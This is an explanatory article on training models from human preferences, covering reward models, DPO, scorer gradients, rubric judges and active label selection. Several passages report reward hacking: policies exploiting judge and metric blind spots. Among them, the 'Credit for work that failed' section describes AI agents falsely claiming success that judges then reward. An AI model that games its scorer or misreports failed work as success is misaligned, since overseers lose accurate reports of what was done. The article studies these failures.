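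| Reward gap | Predicted share of people who prefer the higher-scoring answer | Loss if a person chooses it | Loss if a person chooses the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If 73 out of 100 people choose A, the average loss is lowest when the gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. Gradient descent moves the gap toward this value.

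Real data rarely include 100 opinions on the same pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used only one contractor for most comparisons to save money. The network therefore has to learn what people tend to like from many different pairs. It usually starts as a copy of a language model, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

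The formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change its predictions. Developers therefore choose a zero point, for instance by shifting the rewards so that human-written answers average 0. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-reward option therefore never exceeds 95%.

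Scoring every answer on one scale loses information when people want different things. If half of a chatbot's users love short answers and the other half hate them, short and long answers get the same score, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

One rater may give an answer 7 out of 10 where another gives it 5, and a rater's standards can drift during a day's work. These problems matter little when raters only choose the better of two answers. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially in tasks with simulated robots.

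The researchers also used computer-generated labels to test whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from the true score of each video clip. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, probably because the scores varied so widely that they were hard to predict. In Atari video games, where the researchers had reduced the scores to little more than a plus or a minus, neither kind of label was consistently better.

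A comparison doesn't show how much better the winner is, but ranking several answers recovers some of that information. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. These overlap, so they provide less information than the same number of comparisons on separate prompts. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Keeping each prompt's comparisons together in one update prevented the overfitting and took less computation.

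### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that a system could learn tasks from a small amount of human feedback. With 700 human comparisons per task, their system learned eight simulated robot tasks nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were mixed. The system beat ordinary reinforcement learning at Enduro, a driving game, but never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, which would be hard to reward with a formula.

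*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. In 61% of cases, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those the posts' authors had written. Summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, were preferred 43% of the time. Part of the gain came from writing longer summaries. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with the same method, adjusting for length lowered the preference by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%.

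The reward models also predicted people's choices better than ROUGE did. On summaries from models that had only imitated human ones, ROUGE agreed with people's choices about 57% of the time. On summaries from the models trained with human feedback, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed 62% of the time. The reward models were sensitive to meaning as well as style. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it favoured longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

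In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used the method to build InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers to some 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The full-size InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Training it with reinforcement learning took about 1.6% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

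A reward model can predict a person's choice about as well as another person can. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. When the researchers split the contractors into five groups and left one out of training, reward models predicted the choices of the groups they had learned from 72.4% of the time and the choices of the omitted group 69.6% of the time. This is evidence that the models had learned more than the quirks of particular raters, although all the contractors came through the same few hiring channels and worked from OpenAI's instructions.

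### What a reward model leaves unsolved

For text, a reward model removes most of the cost. The hypothetical training run needed 80,000 hours of human judgement. If 65,000 comparisons, about as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected, were enough to train a reward model, people would need only 3,250 hours at the same pace. At Prolific's recommended rate, the cost would fall from $1.4 million to about $56,000. Training would also no longer have to pause for human judgements after every update.

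Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days) to train their larger policy with reinforcement learning.

The missing gradient remains, too. A reward model is differentiable, but the policy's choice of words still blocks backpropagation. Both OpenAI teams therefore used a policy gradient, with the reward

r(y) − β ln[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started from and β sets the strength of the second term. On average, that term subtracts β times the KL divergence. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model has learned to score, because pushing further eventually makes the answers worse.

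Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes also helps. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, their system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in the video game Pong but not to score, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal of maximising the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The policy that does this best has a known formula,

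π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model at first answers "yes" half of the time, "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0. With β = 1, the best policy answers "yes" 73% of the time. With β = 0.5 the penalty for moving is smaller, and the figure is 88%.

For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it exactly. But the formula also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

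r(y) = β ln[π\*(y) / π₀(y)] + β ln Z.

In a reward gap between two answers to the same prompt, the Z terms cancel. In the yes-or-no case, the gap is ln(0.731/0.5) − ln(0.269/0.5), which is 1, as it should be. The policy's own probabilities therefore contain the rewards. Putting this gap into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss,

−ln σ( β ln[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β ln[π(l)/π₀(l)] ).

Training only requires computing the probabilities that the policy assigns to two existing answers. Ordinary backpropagation works because no words have to be sampled to compute the loss. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

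The researchers who introduced DPO tested it on models with up to 6 billion parameters. It controlled the sentiment of text better than reinforcement learning with a reward model, and it did as well or better at summaries and dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with much simpler code and more stable training. These are strong reasons for a developer with a good set of comparisons and a small budget to try it first.

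DPO's main drawback is that the comparisons stay fixed while the policy moves away from them. The rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw came from a separate reward model, but DPO has the same weakness, since nobody has judged the kinds of answers the policy later learns to write. Developers can collect new comparisons and run DPO again, though this makes it somewhat less simple. DPO also can't learn from a prompt without a comparison, whereas Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers.

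Another weakness is that the loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose training halves the probability of the chosen answer and divides the rejected answer's probability by 100. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, even though the policy is now less likely to write the answer people preferred. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared, which may be worse than either.

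DPO does without a separate reward model, but it still optimises a proxy for human judgement. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the methods that push policies towards the blind spots of an imperfect measure.

### Sending a gradient through the scorer

Audio avoids the problem of discrete words. A speech-denoising network outputs numbers that change smoothly with its parameters, such as how much of each frequency to keep at each moment. If the scorer is also a neural network, backpropagation can run from the score through the audio to the denoising network.

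MetricGAN, which Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *MetricGAN*, developed for cleaning up speech, works this way. Its target is PESQ, the speech-quality algorithm that Quality-Net learned to estimate. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The speech-cleaning network processes some noisy recordings.
2. The PESQ algorithm scores the results, and the scorer network learns to reproduce those scores.
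3. The speech-cleaning network follows the scorer's gradient towards a perfect score.

Repeating the second step keeps the scorer accurate for the sounds that the other network currently produces. Quality-Net stayed fixed, and *Boosting Objective Scores of a Speech Enhancement Model by MetricGAN Post-processing* (2020) reports that Quality-Net's gradient was accurate for only the first few iterations. After that, its estimates could rise while the true scores fell.

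Fu and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 noisy recordings. STOI is a measure of how intelligible the speech is, from 0 to 1.

| Training method | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|
| No processing | 1.63 | 0.702 |
| Ordinary distance loss | 2.03 | 0.753 |
| Policy gradient on PESQ | 2.10 | 0.743 |
| MetricGAN on PESQ | 2.13 | 0.760 |

MetricGAN came first on both measures, although the policy gradient had the advantage of starting from the network trained with the distance loss. In a test with 15 listeners, MetricGAN's output was clearly preferred to that of the network trained with the distance loss. *MetricGAN+* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) later raised PESQ by another 0.3 on a standard data set. One of the refinements, according to *From Evaluation to Optimization*, was to keep training the scorer on old examples so that it did not get worse at scoring them.

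PESQ is itself only a proxy for what people hear. de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, trained a modern system with and without a MetricGAN-style loss. The loss raised PESQ from 3.35 to 3.42 on recordings like those in the training data, but lowered it from 2.21 to 2.16 on a different set. Twelve audio experts preferred the version trained without the loss, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

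The researchers also tested three versions of another system, which used a differentiable copy of PESQ in place of a learned scorer. The version that gave PESQ the most weight scored 3.73 on it, compared with 2.91 for the version that ignored it. But they then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the experts' choices, which gave the version that ignored PESQ a strength of 0.534 and the high-scoring one only 0.095. Under that model, experts would choose the low-scoring version over the high-scoring one about 85% of the time. Training with an accurate gradient made the speech worse because the gradient pointed towards higher PESQ rather than better sound. *The PESQetarian* (2024) had warned that PESQ was not designed for judging such systems, so optimising it could add distortions that it does not penalise.

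A scorer trained on human ratings has the same weakness if it stays fixed. Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, used gradient descent to alter the audio of speech that seven systems had already cleaned, raising the average score from four learned quality predictors. All four scores rose, and for the top-ranked system a light adjustment raised one of them from 3.37 to 4.56. The score from a fifth predictor, left out of the optimisation, changed by no more than 0.03. Eleven listeners rated none of the altered versions they heard above the original.

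The same shortcut exists for image generators. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), training with gradients from an image reward model often raised that model's score while the pictures looked worse and other reward models' scores fell. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a hypothesis that methods with direct access to the gradient are more prone to this. That is plausible, since the gradient shows which small changes to the pixels would raise the score, even if a person would not notice them. Developers can also train image generators with a policy gradient or DPO, as *GARDO* (2025) points out. Neither needs the scorer's gradient, but optimising against a bad scorer is still unsafe.

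### Judge models and rubrics

A judge model is an existing language model with a suitable prompt, so developers can start using it without collecting the tens of thousands of human choices that a reward model still needs. They often give it a rubric, a list of criteria written for the task or even for the individual prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each criterion has a weight, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns these yes-or-no verdicts into one reward.

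Here is an invented rubric for a question about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner.

| Criterion | Weight | Met by the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns about bleeding | 5 | Yes |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | No |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes |
| Invents a dose | −4 | Yes |

The answer scores 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points out of 10, or a reward of 0.3. A developer can see why it got that score and change a weight that seems wrong, which is much harder with a reward model. As with a reward model, the policy learns from these scores through a policy gradient.

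*Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run in which all the judging cost only about $12, which would pay for about 15 minutes of an expert's time at GDPval's rates. The run used about 320 prompts, with an average of 7.4 criteria each. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over the first three passes through the data and then declined.

More criteria mean more requests to the judge. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of requests with a method from exam design. The method treats the judge's verdicts as evidence of an answer's overall quality and selects which criteria to check. Training with this method also scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO training.

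Rubrics can also help when a pass-or-fail reward gives a model little to learn from. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), only about 6.5% of GRPO's groups of answers provided a useful gradient when rewards were sparse. A rubric based on experts' knowledge gave partial credit and improved the results. Two other judge models that had not seen the rubric also scored the trained system's answers higher, so the gain was not limited to one judge's scores.

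The choice of judge affects what the policy learns. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with five different judges and got substantially different scores in medicine and science. Averaging the judges did no better than using the best one, but it helped to give more weight to confident judges and leave out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed.

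*RUBAS* (2026), which uses rubrics to train AI agents to behave safely, found that rubrics revised by people were generally stricter than those written by models. Some criteria written by a model are therefore likely to be too easy to meet.

### How well judges agree with people

The evidence for judge models is best on tasks with a clear outcome. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human verdicts on whether AI agents had completed tasks on a phone. The best judge was 90.9% accurate, and its estimates of 24 agents' success rates had a correlation of 0.97 with the human figures. The study also used several judges to train an agent. A rule-based checker gave the best results, followed by the most accurate of the language models, so a judge's measured accuracy is a useful guide to how well training with it will go.

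Judge models also agree well with humans on open-ended answers when the criteria are explicit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In this small check, two of the researchers graded a sample from 24 points in training, using the same rubrics as the judge.

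Long records are harder for models to judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) had three people label each of 200 runs by AI coding agents. Judge models agreed strongly with the human labels on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had read files it should not have. The models did worse at judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking everything it did across a long log.

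Critics argue that measuring a model judge's agreement with people on ordinary outputs misses the main danger. Model judges have known biases towards long, fluent and confident answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. Wang and colleagues object that a policy trained on a judge's scores learns from another model's approximation of what people want, including its blind spots, and can learn to tailor its answers to the judge. But human raters can also overrate answers with an authoritative tone, and unit tests check only the result. The case against model judges is strongest where their errors reward something the policy can easily learn to do.

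### Credit for work that failed

When a model judges an AI agent's work, the easiest thing for the agent to learn may be to claim success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell real successes from false ones on the customer-service tasks in tau2-bench. Across five judge models and a range of prompts, AUC never exceeded 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. Giving one judge the full task specification changed its AUC from 0.640 to 0.632, so missing information was not the cause.

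Among agents that had failed, the judges also rated those that admitted it as more likely to have failed than those that claimed success. A policy trained on such scores would get more reward for falsely claiming success than for admitting failure. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

*OmniStepBench* (2026) found 143 cases in which a judge gave credit that the record of the agent's actions did not support. Some agents were stuck in a loop, and others wrote text that looked like a command without running anything. The audit relied on a second judge model, so the exact count is uncertain.

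Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, measured how often a judge model with 7 billion parameters passed customer-service runs that had failed. It passed 17.3% of them with a generic prompt and 11.5% with a rubric refined automatically on runs with known outcomes. The difference is only three runs, and overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly, so the method looks promising but unproven.

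Judges can also be too harsh. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that looked only at the outcome wrongly flagged 33% of faultless runs. A 14-billion-parameter judge that checked each step flagged none of them, but an 8-billion-parameter judge doing the same job flagged them all. A method that works with one judge may therefore fail with a smaller one.

A judge that passes even a modest share of wrong answers can be good enough for easy tasks but reward mostly wrong answers on hard ones. Suppose it passes every right answer and 17.3% of wrong ones. If only one of the 16 answers in a group is right, the judge rewards an average of 2.6 wrong answers along with it. If eight are right, it rewards an average of 1.4 wrong answers along with those eight.

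*Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends using a judge's measured error rates to correct the reported quality. If this judge passed 60% of all runs, including every real success, the true success rate would be (0.60 − 0.173) / (1 − 0.173), or about 52%. This corrects the average but does not identify the false passes, so it cannot correct the individual rewards that a policy learns from.

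## Spending a small budget of real evaluations

A developer can get most scores cheaply from judge models and reward models, and can often afford a few measurements of the target metric as well. At GDPval's average of $86 a review, the 1,980 expert comparisons needed to measure one model would cost about $170,000. A developer who can pay for only ten such measurements has to choose carefully which versions of the model to test.

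### Choosing the next version to test

Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model to estimate the metric at every untested setting, along with the uncertainty of each estimate, and a rule that uses both to pick the next test. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings get similar scores and that any group of unknown scores follows a joint bell curve. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes Bayesian optimisation as a method for metrics that take minutes or hours to evaluate.

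Suppose a developer is tuning one setting, from 0 to 10, that controls how strongly training rewards short answers. Experts have scored three versions of the model, giving 55 points to setting 1, 66 to setting 4 and 65 to setting 8. Before any tests, the developer expected a score of about 60 at every setting, with a standard deviation of 10. The developer also assumes that the scores of two settings a distance d apart have a correlation of e^(−d²/8), which is 0.88 for neighbours and 0.14 at a distance of 4. The estimate at setting x and its variance are then

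μ(x) = 60 + cᵀC⁻¹(y − 60)

σ²(x) = 100 (1 − cᵀC⁻¹c).

Here y lists the three scores, C holds the correlations between the tested settings, and c lists the correlations between x and each tested setting. In this example, C⁻¹(y − 60) is −7.58, 7.93 and 3.94. Setting 6 has correlations of 0.044, 0.607 and 0.607 with the tested settings, so its estimate is 60 − 7.58 × 0.044 + 7.93 × 0.607 + 3.94 × 0.607, or about 66.9.

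The most common rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new score would beat the best one so far, counting a worse score as zero. If Δ is the estimate minus the best score so far, this is

EI = ΔΦ(Δ/σ) + σφ(Δ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given value and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it.

| Setting | Estimate | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
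|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.2 | 3.2 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 67.3 | 3.9 | 2.28 |
| 6 | 66.9 | 5.8 | 2.76 |
| 10 | 62.5 | 7.9 | 1.70 |

Setting 5 has the highest estimate, but the developer should test setting 6. It is further from the settings already tested, so it has more chance of scoring well above its estimate. If setting 6 scores only 62, the estimate for setting 5 falls to 64.1, and the best whole-number setting to test next is 10.

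Expected improvement is the best possible rule when one test remains and scores are exact. Human scores are noisy, so a version may have the highest score by chance. For noisy scores, Frazier recommends other rules, including the knowledge gradient, which values a test by how much it is expected to raise the highest estimated score across all settings.

### How many settings it can handle

In 2018 most successful applications had at most 20 settings and a few hundred evaluations. More settings make the problem harder because points lie farther apart. If each setting runs from 0 to 1, the squared distance between two random points averages D/6, where D is the number of settings. If the correlation at distance d is e^(−2d²), then at the average squared distance it is 0.72 with one setting but about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ with 100, so an evaluation reveals almost nothing about the rest of the space.

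Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, found that a simple remedy is to assume from the start that the metric varies more slowly along each setting when there are more settings. If the distance over which scores stay similar grows with the square root of D, the correlation in the example stays at 0.72. With this change, the ordinary method clearly beat more elaborate ones on several realistic problems.

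*BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026) compared the simple method with other leading methods on six problems with 60 to 6,392 settings, mostly using 1,000 evaluations per run. It found no compelling evidence that a more complex statistical model does better than a well-implemented Gaussian process. Some papers that seemed to show otherwise had compared their methods with faulty or outdated versions of the simple one. The choice of test problems also affects which method looks best, since a different one won on each of three artificial test functions.

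A language model has billions of parameters, far more than even 6,392 settings. Cost also limits the number of evaluations, since 1,000 at $170,000 each would cost $170 million. Bayesian optimisation is therefore better suited to choosing a handful of training settings, such as rubric weights or the strength of a KL penalty, while gradient descent adjusts the parameters.

### Screening with cheap evaluations

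A cheap score can be used to choose which candidates get expensive tests. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model and can afford expert reviews of five. A judge model scores all 100, experts review its top five, and the developer keeps the one they rate highest. The table shows the chosen version's average quality, in standard deviations above the average version, assuming that both scores follow bell curves and the experts measure quality exactly.

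| Correlation between cheap score and true quality | Keep the judge's top choice | Have experts review the judge's top five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The best of the 100 versions would average 2.5. With a correlation of 0.7, screening followed by five expert reviews does about as well as reviewing more than 50 versions chosen at random. Even a correlation of 0.3 helps, as long as experts make the final choice.

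The calculation assumes that the judge's scores are as reliable near the top as elsewhere, but the top scores can come from a flaw in the judge, as the highest PESQ scores did for speech. Reviewing a few versions from further down the judge's list can help check for this.

Frazier also discusses multi-fidelity optimisation, which uses both kinds of evaluation throughout the search. One statistical model learns from both the rough scores, which take less time or money to get, and the accurate ones, and the rule determines which kind to collect next. The knowledge gradient works much better here than expected improvement does, because a rough test is useful mostly for what it reveals about other options.

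### Choosing which answers people compare

The same idea can reduce the number of human choices needed to train a chatbot. Here, each real evaluation is one person's choice between two answers, and the statistical model is a reward model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are.

At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested this on a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and collected one choice for each prompt they used. They compared four algorithms:

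- **Offline training** collects every choice on answers from the starting model, then trains the reward model, then the policy.
- **Periodic training** pauses every 25,600 choices to retrain both models from their starting points, then collects the next choices on answers from the new policy.
- **Online training** updates both models after every 64 choices. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm picks two at random for comparison.
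- **Information-directed exploration** is online training with a better way of picking the two answers.

The last method adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. They all use the main network's internal representation of an answer, and together they add well under 5% to the number of parameters. Each member combines a trained network with a fixed random one, which helps keep the members' predictions different where the data are not enough to determine the reward.

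Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every member of the ensemble uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict the probability that a person would choose the first answer. The algorithm then asks a person to choose between the two answers in the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. The example below uses two invented pairs and a four-member ensemble.

| | Predicted chance that the first answer wins | Average | Variance |
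|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Pair B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both outcomes look like a coin flip on average, but only a choice on pair A would show which members are right. In a real case, the task in the prompt was to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

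Earlier online algorithms tended to improve for a while and then collapse. To prevent this, Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number, ε, to every answer's multiplier in the policy gradient. The multiplier had been p − ½, where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the answer beats another one. If p is 0.7, the two answers get 0.2 and −0.2 without ε, which cancel out. With an ε of 0.05, they get 0.25 and −0.15, so on balance the update makes the policy's own answers more likely. This probably helps because making an answer less likely moves probability to text that nobody has scored, which is also a weakness of DPO. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

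Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. At 3 minutes a choice and Prolific's recommended rate, that would cut the cost from about $171,000 to $17,000. Earlier studies of active selection reported two- to fivefold savings on a narrower range of prompts.

These choices came from a simulator rather than people: a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same simulator scored the final policies, so a policy that had learned the simulator's quirks would have scored higher. The simulator is much larger than the policy, which makes it a demanding stand-in for people, but a test with people might show a smaller saving.

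Using human raters would also mean waiting for about 313 rounds of 64 choices, which would take more than 20 months at two days a round. Raters on call could be much faster.

The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving at a million choices, which would match offline training on a billion. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments had only 200,000 training prompts. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's win rate over the starting model,

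w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. To go from a tenfold saving at 20,000 choices to a 1,000-fold saving at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million would be about 230-fold. The law relating label count to attainable reward is a separate question, but this projection clearly depends on small differences between the fitted curves.

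### How one choice trains on 32 answers

Part of the saving comes from using the reward model much more often than the human rater. After each batch of 64 choices, the online algorithms update the reward model and use it to score all 16 answers to each prompt in the batch. They then generate 16 answers to each of 64 new prompts and score those too, without asking the rater for more choices. This gives 32 scored answers per choice, or 640,000 for 20,000 choices.

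The policy's update uses only some of these answers. For each prompt in the first group, the algorithm uses the pair that the rater compared and the pair with the highest and lowest rewards. For each new prompt, it pairs the highest-reward answer with the lowest, and the second-highest with the second-lowest. So for each choice a rater makes between two answers, the policy trains on four pairs, three of which the algorithm picked by reward alone.

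The extra answers take computing time instead of human time, but the reward model's accuracy limits their usefulness. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model. Their best version of this did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their online method.

### Close calls and clear wins

Disagreement within an ensemble is one measure of how useful a comparison would be. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a learner should also consider which comparisons it can already predict. Suppose it estimates the reward gap for one pair as 3 ± 2 and for another as 0.2 ± 0.5. The first estimate is less certain, but its whole range is above zero, so the learner can already predict which answer is better. The second range includes zero, so the learner should request a label for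 that pair.

Their simple rule picks the pair with the largest value of

width − |estimated gap|,

where the width is the number after the ± sign. The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.3. In an example with d unrelated pairs, all but one have a reward gap of 1 and the last has a small gap, ε. A pair needs roughly 1/gap² labels to settle. Always labelling the pair with the widest range spreads labels almost evenly, so the total is about d/ε². The new rule stops labelling a pair once it is settled and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

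Zhao and Jun also prove a guarantee for a more elaborate algorithm, which plans how to divide labels among the pairs. With a chosen probability, it predicts the better answer correctly for every pair in a fixed collection. Apart from start-up costs and logarithmic factors, the number of labels it needs is proportional to

ρ\* = min over λ of max over z of zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / g(z)².

Here z is the list of features describing a pair, g(z) is the pair's true reward gap, λ is each pair's share of the labels, and H(λ) measures how much information those labels give about the reward. The algorithm therefore needs many labels when two answers have nearly equal rewards and labels on other pairs give little information about them.

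A matching lower bound shows that no equally reliable method can do much better. If no true gap is larger than 2, so that at most 88% of people agree on any pair, ρ\* is at most 1.2 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound. If gaps can reach 5, the factor is about 19. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which does not hold for a network whose features change during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, similarly warns that many active methods rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that the quality of these approximations has not been fully studied.

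In tests on real conversations, using features from a frozen language model, the simple rule predicted people's choices better than five other methods, including random selection. But training a good policy doesn't require predicting every choice correctly, because a mistake about two nearly equal answers barely reduces the policy's reward.

This may be why *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) got good results from almost the opposite rule. The study had 30 language models answer each prompt and looked for pairs in which one answer might be much better than the other. One of its rules picks the pair with the highest plausible chance that the first answer wins, given the uncertainty in both rewards. Training on these pairs, with as little as one-sixth of the labels, matched or beat training on data collected in earlier ways. A language model supplied the labels,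 so the saving in human judgements is untested.

The two results suggest that pairs of answers close in quality are useful for determining which answer is better, and pairs with a clear winner for showing a policy what to imitate and avoid. But the studies had different data, models and goals, so a developer should try both kinds of pair on a small batch first.

A comparison can also be uninformative because it involves the wrong pair. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with one good answer and two bad ones. An algorithm that favours uncertain answers may keep comparing the two bad ones with each other because it does not know how they compare with the good one, but those comparisons never resolve that uncertainty. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the policy can stay well below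 the best one for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the KL penalty gets weaker.

Always comparing new answers with the original model's has a different weakness, which is that the original may lose nearly every time. Li and Yan propose comparing the current policy's answers with the previous policy's. They prove that the average shortfall then shrinks steadily with more rounds, but their proof only covers a setting with a small set of possible answers and no prompts.

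### Buying answers to checkable questions

Human labels can also be scarce when checking is automatic, because someone must first supply the correct answer to each mathematics problem. Some developers avoid this by treating the model's most common answer as correct. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that this works briefly and then fails, because training on wrong majority answers makes them even more common.

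One study examined what happens when the developer buys correct answers for 20% of the problems. The best answers to buy are those that would change the training signal most. This change is the distance between two lists of GRPO advantages, one computed with the majority answer and the other with the correct answer. For example, if a model answers a problem eight times, giving 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once, the majority answer is 12.

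| Correct answer | Distance between the two lists of advantages |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0 |
| 15 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 4.9 |
| Something else | 2.8 |

Obtaining the correct label changes nothing if the model's majority answer was already right. It helps most when only a minority of the answers were right, because training can then reward those answers instead of punishing them. If every answer was wrong, the label only stops the model from learning a mistake.

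The distance is unknown until the developer buys the answer, so their method, CARE, predicts it. One small network estimates whether the majority answer is right, using signals such as answer length and agreement. CARE trains on the majority answers rated most likely to be right, buys labels for the doubtful problems with the largest predicted distance, and discards the rest. These are the average scores of an 8-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks.

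| Labels used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 36.5% |
| 20% correct answers, chosen at random | 35.5% |
| 20%, where the model's answers varied most | 36.9% |
| 20%, with the largest true distance | 39.5% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 43.6% |
| Correct answers for every problem | 44.6% |

Choosing the right problems only partly explains why CARE came within a point of full labelling. The other methods with 20% of the labels used majority answers for the remaining 80%, and many of those answers were wrong. Under those conditions, choosing by true distance instead of at random added 4.0 points. CARE could only estimate the distance but scored higher still, probably because it discarded doubtful majority answers. The other methods also scored higher when all majority answers were removed. A developer with a small budget can therefore gain a lot just by leaving out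 doubtful labels.

The saving was smaller for the other models. With a 4-billion-parameter model, CARE scored 37.1% and full labelling scored 41.1%. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, CARE needed 40% of the labels to match full labelling.

### When random selection does as well

Active selection can also take much more time without improving results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it in an online version of DPO, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method first picked the prompts where the policy was least certain of its answers, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in DPO's implied rewards. It did not consistently raise the win rate compared with choosing pairs at random, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

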